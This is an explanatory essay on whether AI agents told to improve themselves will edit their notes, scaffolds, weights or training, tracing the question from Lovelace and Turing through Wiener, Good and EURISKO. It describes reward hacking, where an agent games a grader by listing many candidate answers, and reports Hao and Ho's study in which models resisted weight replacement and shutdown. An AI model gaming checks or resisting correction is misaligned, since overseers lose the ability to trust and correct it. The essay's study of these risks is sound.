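# Whether an AI told to improve its intelligence will change its own design, and what becomes of the instruction

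## What it means for a machine to improve itself on instruction

Machine self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps make a better version of itself. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when each improved version makes the next improvement. For most of its history, the idea was theoretical. In the last few years, engineers have built systems around language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Some of these systems rewrite their own prompts and code. In 2026, several groups also let a model edit the numbers it had learned in training. The process usually starts with an instruction from a person, which tends to be much vaguer than the changes that follow.

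Suppose a person tells an AI agent to become better at mathematics. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It looks at the state of its work, picks an action such as running code or saving a file, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. This agent can edit its notes, its scaffold and its weights, none of which the person mentioned. The notes are text files that the agent reads before each task. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory. The weights are the numbers inside the model that store what it learned in training.

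### Three readings of the order

The agent could improve only its performance on the current tasks, by spending longer on each problem, trying several methods and running a short program to check the result. Its scores would rise, but its notes, scaffold and weights would stay the same, so it would be no more capable the next day. It could instead build a better separate system, for example by training a small specialist model on solved problems and giving it the mathematics problems. The person would then get better mathematics, but the agent itself would not have improved. Or the agent could change itself so that it brings more skill to the next problem.

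An order to "improve general intelligence" can likewise mean scoring higher on a wide range of tests, designing a more intelligent machine, or becoming more intelligent. Writers have never agreed on which they mean. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from six decades. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that designs better machines. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can make changes to itself. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a system that designs and develops its own successor, which is roughly what Good had described.

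The person's wording doesn't settle which kind of improvement they asked for. "Become" suggests that the agent itself should change, but an agent that trains a specialist model and adds it to its scaffold as a tool has both built a separate system and changed itself. Trying harder, building a separate system and changing itself all produce the same evidence on the day, which is more right answers. Which course the agent takes depends on what it can reach, what its training has made habitual, and how the person will check. A test in a fresh session next week would expose an agent that had only tried harder, but a check of tonight's answers would not.

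OpenAI's description of its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, fits this picture. The company says that when instructions leave room for interpretation, the model uses context to fill common gaps and asks a question when the answer could change the result. If the user does not reply, it continues with reasonable assumptions where appropriate. If OpenAI's account of its own product is right, the model's interpretation of an instruction depends largely on its guess about the user.

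Researchers usually call a change self-change only if it lasts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an update as self-evolution only if it persists and alters how the agent acts later. An agent that follows an instruction for just one task does not qualify.

### The parts of a system's own structure

A system's structure is whatever makes it behave as it does. Self-modification is a change the system makes to its own structure that affects its later behaviour. Some parts of the structure are much easier to change than others.

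Notes and prompts are the easiest. The mathematics agent gets a sign wrong in an integral, and writes in its notes that it should check every integral by differentiating the result. At the next session it reads the line and does so. It needed nothing except permission to save a file. (An easy change is not always a useful one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, cite a benchmark on which procedures written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while procedures that models wrote for themselves gave no measurable gain.)

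The agent might also change its scaffold, which many researchers call the harness. For example, it might rewrite its own program so that every answer passes through algebra software before reaching the user. The agent has to write working code to do this, and a bad edit can stop it from running at all. But people can read a scaffold, compare two versions and restore the old one.

Weights are harder to change, partly because a user who talks to a model can change only its prompt. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the weights normally takes specialists, large clusters of computers and a training pipeline. But the edit itself may be tiny. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model edited its own weights, and its accuracy on a set of competition-style mathematics problems rose from 7.0% to 24.7%. One edited model that scored 24.2% differed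 from the original in only 16 numbers. The difficulty is therefore in getting access to the weights and finding the few to change.

An agent could also change the training process that produces its weights: the choice of data, the scoring of answers, and the code that turns both into new weights. The mathematics agent, for example, could rewrite the script that picks the problems for the next training run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes changing the weights from improving the research process. An agent may make training faster yet leave the research that found the speed-up as slow and costly as before, whereas recursive self-improvement uses the research process to improve that process itself. Chen and colleagues describe some industrial pipelines that train a model repeatedly and keep the behaviour it has learned, but gather no knowledge about how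 to run the next round.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term only for systems that get better at making improvements. It adds that each step will then yield exponentially more than the one before, but this does not follow from the definition, because the next improvement may also be harder to find. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the current self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong.

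People also do much of the work in the training process. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists data scientists who work on theory, coders who put it into practice, systems engineers who make small models work at full scale, others who hunt for new data, and safety teams who check what comes out. Some of this work, such as negotiating for an archive of undigitised scientific papers, is not stored in a file, so an agent with access to every file in the company still could not edit it.

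The last kind of change is making a successor, a later version or separate system that takes over the work of the system that made or changed it. For example, the mathematics agent designs a new model, trains it from scratch and hands over the notes. This is the hardest change because it draws on everything listed above, and it can leave the least of the original agent in place.

### What the "self" is

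Whether a successor is the same agent improved or a different system that the agent built depends on where one draws the boundary. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He is concerned with what falls outside the boundary. Something has to generate the signal by which a system is judged better, and he doubts that present models can supply equally good signals for every layer of their own design. In the mathematics example, the signal is an answer key written by a person, so anyone who draws the boundary around the agent and overlooks the key will credit the agent with that person's judgement.

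Whether a machine counts as improving itself depends on what is included in the machine. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, and some of that code is used to improve Claude. The company as a whole, including its staff and computers, is plainly improving itself, but the weights of the Claude model that wrote the code have not changed. Naam observes that people already use "recursive self-improvement" for AI that merely makes human researchers more productive, as well as for much stronger forms of self-improvement.

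The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" form, in which one AI trains another from scratch, from a "hard" form, in which an AI changes its own design and keeps exactly the same memories and goals. When a commenter asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor, the author answered that the memories and goals carry over. The post concludes that the hard form brings no danger of misalignment, meaning an AI with goals its makers did not want. But the definition simply stipulates that the goals survive, so it guarantees at most that no new mismatch appears. Measurement is needed to tell whether a real edit to an agent's weights leaves its goals unchanged.

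The boundary also affects what models choose in tests. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five models and trained separate copies of each to identify "I" with one of five things: the weights, the running process, the family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. The training dialogues contained only statements of identity, with no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things while keeping the rest the same. Copies that identified with their weights rejected having them replaced 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Copies that identified with the running process rejected shutdown 52 points more often, while those that identified with a goal rejected a change of goal only 8 points more often. Most copies did not become more protective of everything, and they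 often became more willing to give up the things they did not identify with.

Given the order about mathematics, a model trained to identify with its weights would regard an edit to them as its own end, because it has learned that different weight values make a different individual, whereas a model trained to identify with its goal would regard the same edit as routine maintenance. Hao and Ho tested choices among labelled options about a maintainer's plans, so their numbers may not carry over to an agent that edits itself. The direction seems plausible for the further reason that the trained models, when given control over a successor, tended to build it as their own continuation.

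### When a system changes itself

The mathematics agent's structure will change only if the agent can modify it, the agent proposes a change, and the change passes an acceptance test, the rule that decides whether a proposed change stays. Each condition can fail separately. Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of one model the same access to their own weights. The smallest made no edit, the second largest submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and only the largest kept an edit that helped.

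Reach is what people control most directly, by granting or withholding permissions. Proposal depends mainly on whether the system treats its own structure as something it could work on. The acceptance test deserves the most attention because it defines "better" in practice. It can be as simple as a person approving or rejecting each edit. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) compares the model's performance before and after each edit on problems hidden from the model, and an edited model that passes writes the next edit.

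Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by who does this checking. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal does the checking while people audit the outcome and control release. In the third, the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the work they survey belongs to the second group and improves a system against a standard it cannot alter. They put systems that also rewrite the standard in a separate category. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and computer science professor, raised that possibility in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He compared self-improvement to asking an AI for a better child, and that child for its own child, and suggested that the task passed down might include refining the definition of "better". After a few generations, the descendants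 could differ greatly from the first.

Even with a fixed test, a change can pass without improving the agent. If the mathematics agent discovers that the grading program accepts any reply containing the correct number, it can pass by editing itself to list fifty candidate numbers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

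### Two separate questions

One question is whether the agent will try to change itself at all. An order to become better at mathematics at least suggests that it should, but an order to prove a particular theorem does not. An agent that edited its own weights to prove the theorem would be pursuing self-improvement as an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps with another.

The other question is how closely the changed agent still follows the person's intent. An instruction is what a person tells a system to do, in words or as a formal objective, and the intent is what the person wanted in giving it. If a teacher wants help explaining algebra to her class, an agent could edit itself to drop its explanations and spend all its effort on the final answer. It could then be better at mathematics by any ordinary test, and she would be worse off even though it hadn't cheated.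 This question is separate from whether the agent changes its own structure, since an agent may rewrite most of itself and serve her well, or leave its structure alone and still misunderstand her.

Gao and colleagues' notation helps to show why the intent is at risk. They write one step of self-change as

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

where Π is the agent before the change (its model, its prompts and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects them), τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the agent afterwards. The person's goal is not a separate input to f. It influenced what the agent tried and how the feedback scored the attempt, and it reaches Π′ through those traces. The agent could of course copy the instruction into its notes, which are part of Π. But a later version can edit the notes too, and will read them with different weights.

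Ada Lovelace argued in 1843 that a machine does only what people have ordered it to do, an objection Alan Turing answered a century later. The mathematics agent doesn't fit her claim neatly, because the person ordered the improvement but not the particular edits.

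## Whether a machine can do only what it is told, 1843 to 1960

Lovelace's 1843 claim was narrower than the objection that now bears her name. She had translated an article by the Italian mathematician Luigi Menabrea about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She added notes that more than doubled the length of the text. Punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom would have controlled the engine's wheels, determining which operation came next and which numbers it acted on.

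### The sentence in Note G

Lovelace opened her last note, Note G, by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths, and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

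Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to produce some results that nobody knew beforehand. In Note F she pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations required. Astronomers had published about 295 numbers describing disturbances in the moon's motion, and only 101 of them agreed exactly from one calculation to another. She expected the engine to remove the usual source of such errors. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and running the engine on them, which might give results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. The encyclopedia entry *Note G* quotes an earlier note in which she supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it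 could work on.

Lovelace accepted that the Analytical Engine could produce results nobody had foreseen, but she denied that it could supply the method. People had to know how to order the engine to do the work, even if they had no idea what the answer would be.

Alan Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Ada Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", though he admitted a year later that the rest of her passage makes it tempting to add the word. The temptation is reasonable, since a machine that can't anticipate any truth can do little more than she said. But she was describing a single machine, which existed on paper. The physicist Douglas Hartree argued in 1949 that her words did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn. She had no evidence of such learning from the machines of her day. Turing agreed, and added that the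 Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed and the right program it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn, Babbage's engine could have learned too. Turing thought this had probably not occurred to Babbage or Lovelace.

### A program that alters itself

By 1947 people were objecting that a machine can do "only" what it is told. Turing (1947) addressed this objection in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* calls this the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. *Turing Sources* dates its publication to 1986, so it had few readers for a long time.

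Turing agreed that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. He also agreed that until then people had given machines only jobs they had thought out in detail, so that the user understood in principle what was going on all the time. But he asked whether people always had to use machines this way. He imagined a machine whose instruction tables (his term for programs) could modify themselves if good reason arose. After some time the instructions might "have altered out of all recognition", yet the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps even getting the kind of results its makers first wanted, but much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who has learned a lot from a teacher but has since worked out even more alone. He felt that people would have to regard such a machine as showing intelligence.

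An ordinary digital computer can change its own instructions because it keeps them in the same store as its numbers. Turing gives the example of an instruction written as 6809430217. The final 17 stands for addition, so the whole means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and leave the result in 4302". Suppose position 6809 holds the number 100 and position 4302 holds another instruction, 7000500017, which adds the number in position 7000 to the number in position 5000. The addition changes this second instruction to 7000500117, which acts on position 5001 instead. The machine has changed one of its instructions by following another exactly.

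Turing had described self-modification without the acceptance test discussed earlier for the mathematics agent. He did not say what would count as a good reason for a change. His standard was that people would have to admit that the work was still worthwhile, so a person would judge the output. He also said that letting a machine alter its own instructions "does not get us very far" by itself. He wanted a machine that learned from experience, but he didn't expect it to build up many new tables unaided, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge.

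Earlier in the lecture he had warned that a computer interprets whatever people tell it "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", so trouble follows unless they say exactly what they mean. He did not connect this warning with the self-altering tables, but it applies to them. An order to become better does not say exactly what the person means, and a machine that can change its own instructions may make its misinterpretation of the order permanent.

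### Turing's replies in 1950 and 1951

Turing's 1950 paper proposes the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation, and then answers objections that a machine could not do well at it. One objection was that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. Turing replied that a machine could help make up its own programs and predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It could also watch the results of its behaviour and modify its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He expected all this in the near future.

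Turing's replies to Lovelace vary in strength. To the objection that a machine can never do anything really new, he answered that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He preferred the version that says a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience. Machines often surprised him, mostly because his calculations of what they would do were hurried and careless. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act of his own rather than to the machine, and he replied that finding a man or a book surprising takes just as much of a creative act.

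Turing thought the objection that machines can never surprise us rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make. They assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, a machine that worked out consequences would add nothing, but it is false. Machines had surprised Turing when he made errors in his own calculations, but a small program he put on the Manchester computer illustrates the point better. It used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

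He returned to the objection with a comparison from nuclear physics. Perhaps a person injects an idea into a machine, and the machine responds a little and then falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. An atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below critical size behaves in the same way. A neutron that enters it from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Everything depends on how many further neutrons each one releases. At an average of 0.5, a single neutron leads to only one more in all. At 1.1, the fiftieth generation contains more than a hundred. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, giving back less than one idea for each idea they received, while a few would build a whole theory out of one. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical and did not claim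 to know. He described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and not as a convincing argument. It does show what is odd about saying that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in, because even in an exploding pile the reaction started with a neutron from outside. (A possible mechanism for such growth in machines came from Good (1962), who imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger one.)

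Turing's more serious answer was the learning machine. Instead of programming an adult mind, he proposed to program something like a child's and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make them less likely. The teacher would also use language. If the teacher typed "Do your homework now", the machine would store the fact that the teacher had said so, combine it with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and derive the command to do its homework, which it would be built to carry out. Some commands would concern how to reason, for instance not to use a slower method once a quicker one is known. Some of these might come from the teacher, but Turing said that the machine might produce others itself by generalising from experience, and it would then follow these as it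 followed the teacher's.

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it. People using a computer normally try to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment, and he noted that they manage this only with a struggle. He added that most programs would make a machine do something that looked senseless or random. He therefore found it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

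There was still a puzzle. A machine follows rules, and the rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it. How can they change? Turing accepted that the complete rules do not change. He explained that the rules which learning alters are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Written as a formula, the machine moves from one state to the next by

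s′ = F(s, x)

where s is everything in its store, x is the input, s′ is the new contents of the store, and F is fixed by the construction of the machine. The program is part of s. Learning can rewrite every line of it while F stays as it was, much as a legislature can replace its statutes without touching the constitution that gives it the power to do so.

This resolves the paradox but leaves open how much of the machine is fixed. A designer may put the learning rule and the reward where the machine can't change them, or may store them with the parts it can change. If the mathematics agent can write to its notes, scaffold, weights and training script, F is only the behaviour of the processor. Fixing only how a chip adds and copies numbers gives the person who typed the order very little assurance. The constitutional parallel leaves the same question open, because the US Constitution contains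 a procedure for amending itself.

Turing gave his most direct answer on BBC radio in May 1951, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he said people need not know what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination before planting a seed. If a program led to something interesting that its author had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and all the originality was ours.

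In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a text from about the same time, Turing wrote that it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure developed into a form somebody had intended all along. He would refuse to give the machine credit for this, which he considered a gross form of cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside. To guard against it, he imagined a schoolmaster who teaches the machine without detailed knowledge of its workings, and a mechanic who may repair it or return it to an earlier state but may not take part in the lessons. The machine would begin with a crude rule for choosing what to do, such as following whichever past choice had the most good outcomes in its favour. By a very late stage of its education, it would probably have investigated for itself how to choose, and might have arrived at a much more sophisticated rule.

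### Surprise and origination

Turing has been criticized for changing the subject by discussing surprise. Delacroix points out in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021) that Lovelace had asked whether the engine could originate anything, not whether it could surprise someone. Most of the things people fail to anticipate are nobody's creation. A rainbow, for example, can fill a person with wonder without being original.

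Delacroix's own account of originality depends on a distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy and can carry on without help. Creative autonomy requires the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own. She applies this distinction to move 37, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016 and whose value no expert had anticipated. It was one of many moves the rules allowed. Delacroix calls it generative because it forced experts to rethink the game. She does not count it as original, because she thinks operational autonomy was enough to produce it.

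Delacroix is right about the hurried calculations. If a man is surprised because he misjudged a voltage, we learn about the man rather than the machine. The learning machine is a better reply to Lovelace. Delacroix acknowledges that it is a different reply, though she doubts that learning in itself gives a machine more than operational autonomy. A stricter test for surprise would require a response that someone had tried and failed to calculate from the complete specification, with nothing broken and no chance involved. No deterministic machine could pass, because a complete and correct calculation would reproduce whatever it did. This test therefore amounts to requiring that the machine not be deterministic.

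The outcome of this argument matters little for self-modification. An agent that rewrites its own training script needs only the kind of autonomy that Delacroix grants AlphaGo. Any harm its edits do will be the same whether or not she would call them original.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought this belief encouraged people to assume they could always step in and change a machine's course. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective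 and dangerous.

His evidence came from checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives each possible move a score such as

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures a factor like pieces gained or mobility, and each w is the weight the programmer chose for that factor. A learning program stops from time to time, goes over the record of past games, and works out which weights would have fitted the wins best. It then plays on with the new ones. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and he concluded that they had escaped from that person's completely effective control. He admitted that the list of factors stayed rigid and that the programs were clumsy in the endgame, where they went on using a strategy that no longer suited a nearly empty board.

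The speed of machines made the problem worse. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but this could happen long after the machine had finished. He compared an operator who has a switch but does not know when to use it to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no feedback about his body's position.

Wiener then gave examples of a different kind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that cannot be sold. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles may win on points but leave the country destroyed, if the rules for victory do not match what the country wants. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. None of these examples requires a machine that outgrows its designer,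 since even a bottle factory running on a simple fixed program could ruin its owner. Wiener does not distinguish between these two dangers.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program of this kind himself, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel accepted that a program might change its own rules, and even that one machine might design a better one, but he held that it could do none of this "until it has been instructed as to how to proceed". He said that to think otherwise was to believe either in magic or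 that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Turing would not have found the last alternative so absurd. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he had said that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that people might really have free will with no way of telling so from their behaviour. The more useful part of Samuel's reply is the phrase about how to proceed. It is true of the method of change but does not cover the change that resulted, because Samuel had told his program how to adjust its weights but not which weights to end up with. If he had known the best ones, he could have typed them in.

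His talk of derived intentions has a similar weakness, because a goal can be derived from someone's instruction by rules they approved and still be one they would reject on sight. The bottle factory's plan to keep producing follows from the goal its owner set, but the owner does not want it at all.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an almost paranoid obsession, and complained of people who blamed the computer for "man's failings". The drafts also show how close their views had once been. In 1952 Wiener had written that machines had no independent will, and that the danger from them was a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings. Samuel quoted this and called the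 conclusion still valid. But the bottle factory fits Wiener's 1952 description, and its owner goes bankrupt whether one blames the person or the machine. Much of the quarrel was about whether to call such a disaster the machine's doing. Their real disagreement was about how much comfort to take from the fact that a person wrote the program.

### Three senses of "told"

A machine can be "told" to do something in at least three senses. Its behaviour is determined if the same program and input always produce it. It is specified if someone described it beforehand, in words or in code, precisely enough that a reader could have recognised it when it happened. It is intended if someone wanted it.

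Suppose the teacher tells the mathematics agent on Monday to become better at mathematics. Every night that week, the agent attempts several hundred old problems, keeps the solutions whose final answers match an answer key, and trains on them. Short solutions reach an answer before the time limit more often than long ones do, so the solutions it keeps contain less and less explanation. By Friday it gets many more answers right but has stopped explaining any of them. The teacher cannot use it, because she wanted help explaining algebra to her class.

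The original files and the inputs determined all of this. An engineer who had kept the files, the problems and the random numbers that the agent drew could run the week again and get the same agent on Friday. On real hardware, small differences in the order of the arithmetic might prevent an exact repeat, but that would not be disobedience. Random numbers are no exception, because they can be counted as part of the input, and Turing observed that an outsider could not normally tell a machine with a random element from one that used the digits of π.

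Nobody specified or intended the loss of the explanations. The teacher wanted the opposite, but her order did not mention explanations. The engineers, who had probably never thought about her class, wrote a rule for keeping solutions. Somebody else wrote the answer key, and a third person may have set the time limit because of cost. The loss arguably followed from these pieces taken together, but only as a theorem follows from axioms, and somebody still has to work it out.

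What people specify can also differ from what they intend. The owner of the bottle factory specified the maximum number of bottles and did not want what he got. Nobody told the mathematics agent to write itself a note to check every integral by differentiating the result, but any teacher would have been glad that it did.

Lovelace's objection is therefore true if "told" means determined, but in that sense it rules out little beyond magic and broken parts. A machine could still rewrite most of its own structure, even against the wishes of the person who gave the order. Some later writers have claimed that an agent will leave its own structure alone, or that an AI will never improve itself unasked. Those claims need a premise about what people specified or intended, which determinism doesn't provide.

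A defender of Samuel could answer that somebody must at least have specified the method of change. Samuel did specify it in his checkers program, where he wrote the rule for adjusting the weights. This is less clearly true of an agent built on a language model. The order "become better at mathematics" contains no method. The agent learned how to edit a training script by learning to continue an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by programmers who were explaining something else. If that counts as instruction in how to proceed, then "instructed" means little more than that human activity was among the causes, and Samuel's claim is again only the uncontroversial one that the behaviour was determined.

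### Responsibility for a machine that learns

Samuel complained about blaming the computer, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines there may be nobody else to blame. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. This is fair as long as that person has control over the machine, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. Matthias held that when a machine goes on learning in use, its maker and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will later do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

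In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejected this conclusion. He argued that moral responsibility is a flexible, changing practice that can extend to new technological entities. This seems right about how people behave, since they do find ways to demand answers when something new goes wrong. It is less helpful to the teacher, who needs to know which person should put things right. An agent with no money or reputation is a poor candidate for that.

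Matthias's argument looks weaker at an earlier step, because people often have to answer for things they could not have predicted in detail. A dog's owner does not know whom the dog will bite, or when, but can know that it might bite and can keep it on a lead. The company that let the mathematics agent retrain itself every night could not have predicted that the explanations would disappear, but it could have predicted that an agent selected for correct final answers would lose something the answer key did not measure. It could also have had a person read a few of the solutions before each new version replaced the old one. Since it could have foreseen that much, it can fairly be blamed for leaving out the check. Matthias still has a point about harm that no reasonable check would have caught, since it is harder to say whether the company should pay for that too.

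## Good's argument and the first programs that changed their own methods, 1965 to 2007

Samuel accepted in 1960 that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how to proceed. I. J. Good thought a sufficiently intelligent machine could work this out for itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected such machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

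### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" holds if more intelligent designers can make more intelligent machines. In symbols, g(i) is the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence i can make, and the assumption is that g always rises with i. People, with intelligence h, made the first ultraintelligent machine, so its intelligence m is at most g(h). Since m is greater than h, g(m) is greater than g(h), which is at least m. The machine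 can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine it designs.

Machines could improve with every generation without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale, and that a designer scoring i builds a machine scoring g(i) = 100 + i/2. The machines then score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, but never reach 200. The gains shrink, as the disturbance does in Turing's subcritical pile. Good needed a premise about how much each generation adds to the next, and he didn't supply one. He thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but that covers only the first step.

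### Ability and motive

Good's argument has another gap. His premises establish that an ultraintelligent machine would be able to redesign itself or build a better successor, but not that it would have any reason to do so. The machine might never use this ability, just as most people who could learn Latin never do.

Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This would remove the machine's fear of losing its job if it regarded the improved version as itself, which Hao and Ho's models that identified with their weights might not have done. But Good's reply shows only that the machine could improve itself, and a machine content with its job might neither do that nor design a better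 one.

In Good's essay, the most obvious source of a motive for self-improvement is people. He opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, although he admitted that the value might be negative. Anyone who believed human survival depended on such a machine would have good reason to order it to keep improving. Adding that order as a premise makes Good's argument much stronger. He did not argue that a machine given some unrelated order would redesign itself to carry it out. Whether it would became a pressing question after 2000, with proposals for "seed AI", a program built to improve itself.

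Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." People would have to know that the machine was docile before they could trust its advice on control. The machines it designed would also have to be docile, and Good's argument about intelligence doesn't imply that they would be.

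### Rules that change other rules

Good did not explain how to build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Samuel's checkers program had adjusted its weights by a rule that stayed fixed. But by the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had a program that could edit its own rules, including some of those it used to edit rules, as he explained in *EURISKO* in 1983.

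Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM found new concepts but could not find new heuristics. Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to discover heuristics as well as concepts.

EURISKO kept each concept in a record called a unit, which the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares to a box with slots for information. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for its classes of weapon and for the name of the person who typed it in. It also had two scores from 0 to 1,000. Worth measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and EURISKO cut it from 500 to 100 as it found in simulated battles that heavy armour made ships immune to them. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO itself. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time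 looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

Heuristics were units too. Each had slots for the conditions under which it applied and for the actions it took, and each had a Worth. The program kept lists of tasks, picked a promising one, and looked for heuristics that might help. Other things being equal, it preferred those with higher Worth. A heuristic that could modify an energy gun could equally well modify another heuristic, so Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. (EURISKO later introduced one anyway, and kept it because running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts.)

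Lenat describes one such change in detail. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Under another heuristic, anything used often and successfully was worth generalising, so the program added a task to generalise H12. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a more careful test for whether it was. The quick test joined its conditions with AND, which a further heuristic changed to OR, producing a new rule, H12′.

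If the quick test was "A AND B", both conditions had to hold before H12 went any further. Changing it to "A OR B" let H12′ continue when only one held, so H12′ passed its quick test much more often. But EURISKO deleted H12′ because it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and the new test was no faster to run.

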